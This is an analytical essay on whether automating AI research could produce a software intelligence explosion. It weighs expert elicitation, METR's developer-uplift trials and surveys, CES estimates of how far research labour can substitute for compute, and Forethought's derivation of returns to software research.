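Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, ask what would happen if a company's researchers became slower, fewer and less able. If progress would suffer badly, they argue, then making researchers faster, more numerous and better should help a lot. The *Slow corporations* post compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute, equal to running 10 million of Nvidia's H100 chips for a year:

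| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company's now | Level of the world's 100 best |

SlowCorp has enough chips to use up its compute within the week. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so AutomatedCorp should be at least about 10 times as productive as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times. The number of employees rises fivefold in the first step and fiftyfold in the second to allow for crowding, which gets worse as a company grows.

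By this argument, anyone who thinks compute is such a tight limit that extra researchers would hardly matter must either accept that SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp or explain why adding labour differs from taking it away. One explanation is that companies have already balanced labour and compute. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where losing most of the water ruins the harvest but having 100 times as much barely improves it.

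They doubt that this makes a big difference. The compute used in AI research grew by more than seven orders of magnitude in the 12 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system, and labour remained useful. Companies also can't hire humans who think 50 times as fast, so there is no reason why the gains from faster thinking should run out at human speed. To aliens who think 50 times as slowly as humans, moving up to human speed would look much as moving up to AI speed looks to us, and they would be wrong to assume that the gains run out at their own speed.

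The Slack poll gives a little evidence of an asymmetry, though for compute rather than AI help. The same six researchers expected a tenfold cut in compute to reduce their speed by 40%, but a tenfold increase to raise it by only 18%.

Even if one accepts the symmetry, the answer depends on an intuition about SlowCorp, a company nobody has observed. The thought experiment tests whether two beliefs are consistent but doesn't independently measure either. Its 20x figure is also for a stronger workforce than ASARA, with 2,500 times NormalCorp's labour and only world-class researchers, so the figure for ASARA would be lower. Forethought listed it only as a "big multiplier", without a number.

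### What formal elicitation adds

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for turning experts' judgements into numbers or probability distributions. People use it in fields such as nuclear safety and volcanology, where they have to make decisions without waiting for data. In the method developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, experts first answer calibration questions, giving ranges for quantities whose true values the organisers know. When combining the experts' answers, the organisers then give more weight to those whose ranges are narrow and usually contain the true value. Neither the five interviews nor the Slack poll included calibration questions, so Researcher 3's 20x counted as much as Researcher 1's 1.5x.

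Formal panels are often small too, so it is more important to choose people with a range of informed views. Forethought found its five interviewees through its professional networks and considers them most representative of researchers who expect relatively fast AI progress over the next decade.

Organisers usually try to collect first answers independently, so that experts don't influence each other. One of the five was glad to hear that others saw compute as a bottleneck, because a software-only explosion "just sounds terrifying". This person had apparently learned others' views during the interview, and also wanted one answer to be true.

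Small changes in wording can have large effects even with many respondents. In an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated the same for every *occupation*, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116, although an AI that can do every task can do every occupation. Respondents also gave later forecasts when they estimated the probability by a given year than when they estimated the year for a given probability. A larger sample reduces the effect of unusual individuals, but it doesn't show which wording produces more accurate forecasts.

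Breaking a question into parts, known as decomposition, works best when people know more about the parts than about the whole. A researcher may well know how much time a team loses to bugs, but how much a workforce 900 times larger would gain from better priorities is no easier to judge than the total speedup. Most of Researcher 3's very large product comes from guesses of 10x to 100x for better priorities and 10x for smaller experiments.

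The interviews had some useful safeguards. Everyone considered the same precisely described scenario, started from a real project and had to name bottlenecks before giving a final view. Forethought also published the interview script and each person's figures, so readers can see how much the average depends on one respondent. But the interviewer did not ask for probability ranges or hold a second round in which people could revise their answers after seeing the arguments.

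### How well people judge the help they already have

No calibration question about ASARA can have a known answer. The closest available test is whether people can judge how much present-day AI speeds them up, which also requires imagining the same work under different conditions.

METR ran such a test in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. It randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them faster, overestimating its effect on their time by about 40 percentage points on average, according to a later survey report (METR, 2026).

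A second trial, which METR (2026) began in August 2025, had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, a speed-up of about 1.2x. For the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time. Both confidence intervals included zero, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

METR thinks the figures are probably a lower bound because the developers who expected the most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they kept some tasks out of the study. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take them 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged people further. As AI speeds developers up more, fewer will agree to work without it, so this kind of trial will become harder to run.

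Self-reports are much higher. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. But when METR asked about the *value* of their work, the medians for three different questions were between 1.4x and 2x. People may use AI for things they would otherwise not have bothered to do. Suppose someone spends a tenth of the week having AI build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, that week's output would have taken

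$$0.9 + 30 \times 0.1 = 3.9 \text{ weeks}$$

so the person could truthfully report a speed-up of almost 4x, even if the website was hardly worth having.

Even the answers about value showed signs of exaggeration. METR's employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest figures of any group. Seven respondents put their gain at 10x or more on at least two questions. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The survey had its own selection problem, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

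Surveys inside AI companies cover work closer to what takeoff models describe, but they haven't been more rigorous. Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, and the one for Mythos was a Slack poll of 130. A thread quoted by LessWrong user wunan notes that heavy users in one of Anthropic's earlier surveys reported a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x, so a few very large answers pulled up the average. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

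METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. Its own survey had several safeguards, including differently worded versions of the same question and a check for contradictions that led METR to remove 10 of 359 responses. Such checks catch careless answers but not errors that people make consistently.

Kwa avoided self-reports by trying to infer the uplift of Anthropic's researchers from an eightfold rise in the code they merged. But the result depends on how far extra code can substitute for the rest of the research process, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

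An outside assessment of Anthropic has since measured something closer to the quantity in the takeoff model. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The figure ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4x when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, which would mean AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8x.

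Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even so, the estimate makes the bottom of Forethought's range look too low. Forethought allows for a speed-up of only 2x over the 2020 to 2024 pace after AI has replaced every researcher. Anthropic appears to be close to 2x already, while people still do part of the research, and METR found no obvious bottleneck to the pace rising further over the next year. The comparison is rough, because METR measured overall improvement on well-defined tasks and Forethought's figure is for software alone. It also does little to narrow the top of the range, because no company has yet had AI supplying hundreds of times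 as much research labour as people do.

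## Whether research labour can replace computing power

Most of the researchers Forethought interviewed expected the running time of experiments to limit even a huge AI workforce. The strength of that limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input, such as research labour, can replace another, such as compute for experiments.

Research labour and computing power are partly substitutes and partly complements in AI research. Electric and petrol vans are substitutes for a delivery company because it can use either, so a shortage of one hardly matters. Vans and drivers are complements. A company with ten vans and ten drivers could hire more drivers to keep the vans on the road all night, but any drivers beyond that would have nothing to drive. Similarly, researchers with more time can design smaller and better experiments, which saves compute. But an idea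 that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and thinking harder may not replace the large test run.

Economists usually describe such cases with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula:

$$R = \left[\alpha L^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\,C^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Here $L$ is labour and $C$ is experiment compute, both measured as multiples of their present level, so research input $R$ is 1 today. As before, $\alpha$ is the weight of labour. The elasticity of substitution is $\sigma$ (sigma), and $\rho$ (rho) expresses the same thing in a form that is easier to calculate with. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company will use $\sigma$ per cent more compute per worker. The inputs are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 ($\rho$ is positive) and complements if below 1 ($\rho$ is negative). At exactly 1 ($\rho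 = 0$), the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function in Forethought's law of motion.

### The cap on speed

When $\rho$ is negative, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute held at 1, unlimited labour therefore raises research input only to $(1-\alpha)^{1/\rho}$. With equal weights and $\rho = -0.4$, this is

$$0.5^{\,1/(-0.4)} = 0.5^{-2.5} \approx 5.7$$

Tom Davidson works through this calculation in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and treats the result as a maximum speed. A company with trillions of superintelligent researchers and today's chips would make progress at most 5.7 times as fast as now. At $\rho = -0.2$, the maximum is $0.5^{-5} = 32$. The last column below shows the speed with 900 times today's labour, the amount Forethought uses to define ASARA.

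| $\sigma$ | $\rho$ | Maximum speed | Speed with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2x | 2x |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5.7x | 4.8x |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32x | 10x |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024x | 17x |
| 1 | 0 | No maximum | 30x |

In these figures, research input equals the speed of progress. Forethought's law of motion also includes a crowding penalty of $\lambda = 0.6$, which would lower the 5.7 to 2.8.

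The cap also depends on the weights, and equal weights are only a convenient starting point. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, each input's share of spending equals its present weight. The best figures Whitfill knew of for OpenAI in 2024 were $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute. These give compute a weight of 0.59 and lower the cap at $\rho = -0.4$ from 5.7 to 3.8. Epoch AI's estimate of research compute for the same year is about $4.5 billion, which covers experiments, synthetic data and everything else outside the final training runs. With the same salaries, compute would have a weight of 0.87 and the cap would be 1.4.

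### How complements stop acceleration

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider an AI that can fully replace a human researcher, so that better software means more researchers on the same chips. They derive when this leads to explosive growth. In the notation of Forethought's law of motion, where $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, the conditions are:

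- **If $\sigma$ is above 1,** growth is explosive when $\lambda > \beta$. The weight $\alpha$ drops out, because abundant labour can take over from compute. With Forethought's medians, $\lambda/\beta$ is 2.4, comfortably above 1.
- **If $\sigma$ is exactly 1,** growth is explosive when $\lambda\alpha > \beta$. This is the condition $r > 1$, and the medians give 1.2.
- **If $\sigma$ is below 1,** growth is explosive only when $\beta$ is negative, so that ideas get *easier* to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without any AI.

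Explosive growth here means growth that never stops accelerating, and a takeoff could be very fast without it. But even a $\rho$ slightly below zero can end acceleration early. As labour becomes abundant, each further 1% adds less to research, so $r$ falls. With Forethought's medians, $r$ starts at 1.2, and at 900 times today's labour it is 0.81 if $\rho = -0.1$ and 0.49 if $\rho = -0.2$. Progress would jump to 17 times its present speed in the first case and 10 times in the second (before crowding), then slow down. For $r$ to stay above 1 at that point, $\rho$ would have to be above about −0.05, or above about −0.16 if $r$ had started at 2.

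### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu also made the first estimate of $\sigma$ for AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 and compared changes in compute per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of compute. A steeper relationship means a larger $\sigma$.

The baseline analysis treats raw compute as the input to research. A second version instead counts how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. If the largest training run grows tenfold, the same chips can run only a tenth as many full-size experiments. The same is true of experiments at a fixed fraction of full size.

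The baseline gave a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The frontier-experiment version gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without more frontier-scale experiments. Whitfill and Wu then varied the data and methods (standard errors in brackets):

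| Variation | $\sigma$, raw compute | $\sigma$, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Wage changes inferred from local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

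They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is true of the frontier-experiment column, but the raw-compute column is less stable. In that column, $\sigma$ falls just below 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements, when different compute prices are used, and the estimate from 2020 onwards is too imprecise to show whether $\sigma$ is above or below 1.

The two versions reach different results because they price compute differently. Companies devoted a growing share of their budgets to compute. Raw compute was getting much cheaper relative to wages, so by that measure the growing share means companies were substituting compute for labour. But the largest training runs grew so fast that a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive relative to wages. If companies spend a larger share of their budgets on experiments even as these get more expensive,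 that suggests they can't replace them with labour.

The frontier-experiment estimate also has a serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The ratio of research compute to training compute determines the number of frontier experiments, so this assumption makes one of the estimate's two inputs constant. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, so it is unsurprising that this version explains 98% of the variation.

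Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending in 2024 suggests a research-to-training ratio of about nine to one, instead of one to three. Part of the difference probably comes from what counts as training, because Epoch AI included only the final run for each released model and left out the trial runs before it. A ratio that was wrong by the same factor every year would not affect either estimate of $\sigma$, but a ratio that drifted between 2014 and 2024 would affect both.

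Some of the other data are rough as well. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Some companies got compute through partnerships and paid staff largely in shares, so they may not have based their decisions on market prices.

Better accounts would reduce these errors but would not show which version is right. That depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the correct input, controlling for the size of training runs should leave $\sigma$ unchanged, but the control reversed the answer. This counts against the baseline, although the baseline has the better data. Whitfill has also agreed that $\sigma$ may change over time, which would make it harder to extrapolate to a workforce hundreds of times larger. Cunningham and colleagues,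 including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and propose experiments to settle the matter.

The evidence on whether AI research needs large experiments is mixed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, accept that a software-driven intelligence explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but they consider it unclear whether experiments must grow that way. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at very large scales, though researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones, and more research could improve those extrapolations.

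### Borrowing a value from manufacturing

Before Whitfill and Wu's paper, sceptics of a software intelligence explosion had to take $\sigma$ from elsewhere. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett cite Oberfield and Raval's estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of about −0.4. Erdil and Barnett say that complementarity this strong would make a software explosion fizzle out before efficiency had improved even tenfold.

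The figure comes with no calculation, and Davidson was not sure where it came from. Forethought's medians give a similar answer. With $\rho = -0.4$, $r$ falls from 1.2 to below 1 once labour has grown 2.3-fold, which in this model means software has also grown 2.3-fold.

Erdil and Barnett admit that they know of no good estimate for AI research, but they offer two other pieces of evidence. The first is that, among the software fields they have studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* had already suggested that better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. The pattern fits that explanation, but it would also appear if companies had invested heavily in both researchers and chips. The second is that programming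 libraries and AI coding tools had automated much research work without dramatically speeding up research. METR's later evidence of an AI-driven speed-up at Anthropic makes this less convincing.

Some of Davidson's replies concern how economists estimate $\rho$. The estimates range from about −1.2 to −0.15 and typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by only about a factor of two. A software explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the CES formula over such a range. The estimates also describe what happens when a factory gets more workers, while AI research would get smarter and faster workers as well.

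Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero. Davidson takes an explanation from Charles Jones, the economist behind the law of motion. In the short run, a company can't do much with extra workers because its equipment is designed for the old number, but over time it finds methods that suit its new mix of inputs. Davidson expects AI researchers to make this adjustment in days or weeks instead of decades. In principle they could replace compute entirely by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, though this would be hopelessly impractical. The adjustment could take longer than Davidson expects, because finding methods that need less compute is itself AI research, and if it requires large experiments, fast thinking alone won't finish it in weeks.

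Another group of replies is about the supply of experiments, which isn't fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. But more efficient algorithms also make the company's largest models more capable, and an experiment that uses 1% as much compute as the largest training run still uses 1%, however good the algorithms become. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, note that this is why efficiency gains alone do not remove the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's analysis.

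Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. It should have slowed if such experiments were the bottleneck. This is a good argument against a value of $\sigma$ near zero, provided the number of experiments also fell at the companies doing the research. A company that raised its spending on experiments in step with its training runs could have kept running the same number, and we can't tell from Whitfill and Wu's data whether any did.

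The sceptical argument is much stronger when it is about the size of experiments than when it is about chips in general. As Greenblatt and Lifland pointed out, labour remained useful even as research compute grew enormously. If labour and compute were strong complements, labour should have become the bottleneck long ago, and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper, but that share grew. Sceptics can explain this if the scarce input is frontier-scale experiments, because companies then had to buy far more compute just to keep running the same number of them.

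Davidson puts the most weight on two further replies. First, the caps implied by economists' estimates are implausibly low. After talking to AI researchers about what abundant labour could do with fixed compute, Davidson finds a maximum speed below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Second, AI could improve by several routes, including better use of existing models and training on AI-generated data, and a shortage of compute would have to block all of them.

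Forethought concludes that $\rho$ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that the value of exactly zero it had used in its modelling now seems a bit too high. Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion, defined as at least five orders of magnitude of effective compute in under a year without new hardware, at 10% to 40%. He also argues that whether $\rho$ is −0.2 or 0 makes little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. This is roughly right at first for the speed of progress, since 900 times the labour makes progress 10 times faster at −0.2 and 30 times faster at 0. It is wrong for acceleration when $r$ starts near Forethought's median of 1.2, because at −0.2 progress would already be slowing down by the time labour had grown that much.

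The manufacturing analogy is a reason not to assume that $\rho$ is exactly zero, since labour and capital are often complements elsewhere, but it is too loose to supply a value. AI researchers routinely do something like testing at a thousandth of full size and extrapolating, which a washing-machine factory can't do with a new production line. Takeoff models also need more precision than an analogy can provide. Moving $\sigma$ from 0.71 to 0.91 raises the cap from 5.7 to 1,024, and that change in $\sigma$ is smaller than most of the standard errors in Whitfill and Wu's table. But Davidson's range is no better measured, since it comes mainly from a judgement about the maximum speed, which the formula converts into a value of $\rho$.

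### What the takeoff models assume

Many models assume in advance whether research labour can replace compute. Kwa's simple model for METR uses Cobb-Douglas, so more labour can raise research output without limit even if compute is fixed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* leaves out labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. It notes that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to their labour, but leaves this to future research.

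The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes the bottleneck explicitly. It uses the CES formula to calculate how many experiments a company can run from its coding labour and experiment compute. The model first applies diminishing returns to both inputs, so a hundred times as much coding labour counts as only ten times as much, and ten times the compute counts as about 4.5 times as much. The median $\rho$ is −0.155, which makes labour and compute slight complements.

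METR describes the project's assumption about labour and compute as similar to Cobb-Douglas. This is fair for small changes, but a $\rho$ of −0.155 caps the gain from adding labour alone, at about 88x if labour and compute have equal weights. The model has its own weights, and the forecasters are very unsure where the cap is. Their 90% range for the pace of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2.0 to 201 times the present pace. With equal weights, these ends would correspond to a $\rho$ of −1 and −0.13, which is almost the whole range of economists' estimates for other industries. At the low end, automating all coding could at most double the pace of research, while at the high end compute would hardly limit coding labour until very late.

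The AI Futures Model caps only the number of experiments, so an AI with better research taste can still speed up progress without more compute. In Forethought's version of the argument, smarter researchers count as part of the labour whose contribution is capped. The same $\rho$ therefore limits progress less in the AI Futures Model than in Forethought's version.

Kwa, after discussing the model with its developers, questioned whether the CES formula holds at such extreme ratios of labour to compute. The developers' estimates all concerned human researchers, such as how they would perform with ten times the compute or with unlimited coding labour. A superhuman AI researcher might learn to run each experiment with less compute. AI workers might also coordinate better than people, so adding more of them would cause less crowding. In either case, values that fit human researchers would overstate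 the bottleneck.

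## Returns to research once AI does the research

In takeoff models, progress accelerates after full automation only while $r$, the returns to software research, is above 1. Compute bottlenecks lower $r$, which also depends on how quickly researchers use up the easy ideas. The only evidence on how quickly that happens comes from human research. Most estimates of $r$ are close enough to 1 that a modest error could change the forecast from acceleration to slowdown.

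Forethought illustrates $r$ with a toy model in which all AI progress consists of writing papers. One AI starts out writing one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the second needs six papers, which two AIs write in three months, and the third needs 18, which four AIs write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps doubling.

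If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and efficiency in the toy model becomes infinite after eight months. The slowing case corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.6 and the accelerating case to about 1.7. At $r = 1$, each doubling needs twice as many papers as the last, but there are twice as many AIs to write them, so every doubling takes the same time.

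### What the human record shows

If research input and software efficiency both grow exponentially, $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method, and they developed statistical versions that allow for noise and scarce data. In image recognition, the compute needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Erdil and colleagues measured research input by counting the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Their central estimate of $r$ was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought considers this the best available estimate for AI.

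They applied the same approach to other kinds of software:

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (solving logic puzzles) | 3.5 |

The chess, linear programming and satisfiability programs mostly did not use deep learning, and the reinforcement learning figure is about how much training data a system needs, not how much compute. Forethought also made a rough estimate of $r$ = 4 for algorithms in general, because they typically improved by 28% a year on large problems while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. The choice of field can therefore change the estimate by a factor of four or five before any adjustment for automation.

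Within a field, the estimate of $r$ depends on which researchers one counts. For chess, Erdil and colleagues say one could defend counting either only the people who work on the leading engines or everyone who studies game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrower group often grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, and faster growth in input means a lower $r$.

Economists have the same trouble elsewhere. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured research returns across several industries and wanted to include the falling price of light. They gave up because they could not construct a series covering all the relevant research, which included work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Erdil and colleagues want a measure of research input to at least predict progress better than assuming research has no effect, but they report that often no available measure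 does.

All of these estimates come from periods when research labour grew gradually. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, and even at that pace ASARA's 900-fold increase would take eight years.

### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five steps

Forethought tries to bridge this gap by starting from 1.4 and adjusting it for each way ASARA's situation would differ from that of image-recognition researchers. The last column below gives the final $r$ that results from leaving out that adjustment and keeping the others.

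| Step | $r$ after the step | Basis | Final $r$ without the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from image recognition | 1.4 | Data from a related field | |
| Add gains in capability | 2.8 | Analogy and judgement | 0.6 |
| Add post-training | 4 | Judgement | 0.8 |
| Stop the growth of experiment compute | 3 | Judgement | 1.6 |
| Fix the scale of hardware | 1.7 | Data, applied by analogy | 2.1 |
| Let returns worsen over time | 1.2 | Analogy and judgement | 1.7 |

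A company that doubles its training efficiency can train a more capable AI on the same chips. Forethought asks how many doublings of the number of AI researchers would be as useful as this gain in capability. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of how productivity varies between people suggest about 2.5. Forethought chose 2 and therefore doubled its estimate of $r$. Choosing 1.7 would have made its final estimate 1.02, and choosing 2.5 would have made it 1.5.

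Companies also improve a model after its main training run, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it software for using tools. Anthropic once estimated informally that this post-training work had gained it about as much as better training algorithms had, which would be a reason to double $r$ again. Forethought raised $r$ by only 45%, because these gains may run out quickly unless the underlying model also improves.

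Researchers have had more compute for experiments every year, but in this scenario that growth stops. Forethought lowered $r$ by a quarter to account for this. It limited the reduction to a quarter because it thinks the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of compute, so the number of such experiments companies could run has not increased much. Forethought also considers experiments less of a bottleneck for post-training.

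**Hardware scale.** Each new generation of hardware let researchers look for algorithms that only work at that scale, where nobody had yet found the easy gains. With fixed hardware, there would be no new scale to explore. OpenAI had measured progress in image recognition at a fixed level of performance, which excludes such gains, and found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months. Forethought therefore multiplied $r$ by 9/16, the ratio of a nine-month doubling time to OpenAI's. But OpenAI's figure covers 2012 to 2019 and the nine-month figure runs to 2022, so the choice of years may explain some of the difference.

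**Worsening returns.** Returns diminish faster in most fields than in software, and Forethought expects software to become more like those fields. It assumes that $r$ falls linearly to zero as software efficiency reaches its ceiling, which it puts 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs) away for this step. Each OOM therefore lowers $r$ by 0.17. At the historical pace of one OOM every two years, software efficiency would rise by about three OOMs by 2030, lowering $r$ by 0.5. In a variant of the model that starts from present-day AI, Forethought skips this step and uses $r = 1.7$.

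Together, the two upward steps multiply $r$ by 2.9 and the three downward steps multiply it by 0.3, so the final value of 1.2 is close to the starting value. This closeness makes 1.2 look better supported than it is. Only the starting value and the 9/16 come from measurements of AI software, and neither measurement involved automated research. Forethought gives $r$ a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, which seems right for an estimate built this way.

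Forethought also estimated $r$ without the step from capability to extra researchers, which it considers especially speculative. It counted only improvements that let a company run more AIs on the same chips. A fourfold gain in training efficiency should cut the compute needed to run an AI by a factor of two to four, so Forethought lowered the 1.4 to about 1. It then raised the result to between 1 and 2 to account for methods such as distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. It concluded that $r$ was still fairly likely to exceed 1. But this check leaves out all three downward steps of the main chain, and applying them would lower the range to between about 0.3 and 0.6.

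### What a given value of r implies

Forethought writes $p$ for $\lambda\alpha$, which is how many times the pace of progress doubles when the number of parallel researchers doubles. Each doubling of software then changes the next doubling time by a factor of

$$2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r} - 1\right)}$$

With Forethought's median $p$ of 0.3, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last if $r$ is 0.6, 0.97 times as long if $r$ is 1.2, and 0.89 times as long if $r$ is 2.4. The table adds up the doubling times, starting with eleven days for the first doubling, based on Forethought's median speed-up. It keeps $r$ constant and ignores the ceiling.

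| $r$ | Time to improve software 1,000-fold | Time to improve software 1,000,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 230 days | 3.2 years |
| 1.2 | 98 days | 167 days |
| 2.4 | 70 days | 91 days |

A thousandfold improvement would take two and a half years at the pace before automation. Even with an $r$ of 0.6, it would take less than eight months, mostly because of the initial speed-up. Doubling $r$ from 1.2 to 2.4 would save only four weeks, while halving the initial speed-up at $r = 1.2$ would add 98 days. The value of $r$ affects how far a fast period goes much more than whether there is one. Forethought points out that progress could be very fast for a while even if it is slowing down.

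### Ho and Whitfill's case that the evidence is weak

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill estimated the returns to research in three fields of AI, using published papers as the measure of research input. Their central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues list the 90% intervals as 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, the only interval entirely above 1.

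Ho and Whitfill warn that these figures are much less reliable than they look. The count for language models leaves out work in other fields that language models later used. For example, nearly all language models use the transformer design, which contains "residual connections", an idea heavily inspired by computer vision. Counting every computer vision paper would not fix this, because most have nothing to do with language.

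Their second method uses the inputs of a single company. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022, its staff grew 2.3-fold, and the training efficiency of language models grew about threefold. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Ho and Whitfill weight compute by its share of research spending, which they put at 0.67, the midpoint between two guesses. The returns are the growth of efficiency divided by the weighted growth of the inputs:

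$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

This estimate leaves out what OpenAI learned from outsiders. Universities probably added researchers and compute more slowly than OpenAI did, so including them would lower the growth of inputs and raise the estimate. The uncertainty in the numerator, 1.1, is a bigger problem. The lowest and highest estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, 1.5-fold and tenfold a year, would give returns of 0.35 and 2.0.

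Both methods also assume that efficiency grew at a constant rate, because researchers have only an average rate for each field. Ho and Whitfill think the evidence for a constant rate is weak and that growth may have accelerated with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

All of these figures are for $\lambda/\beta$, which applies when every research input grows. When only labour grows, the figure is $\lambda/\beta$ times labour's weight, which is about a third if compute's share is 0.67. Ho and Whitfill note that this adjustment puts all their estimates below 1. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, and even tenfold efficiency growth would give about 0.7.

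Forethought deducted a quarter for the same problem, compared with Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds. With a two-thirds deduction, Forethought's chain would end at about 0.5. Forethought gives labour a weight of 0.5, which would halve $r$ if experiment compute had grown as fast as the number of researchers, and the chain would then end at about 0.8. At that weight, a deduction of only a quarter is justified if useful experiment compute grew just a third as fast as labour.

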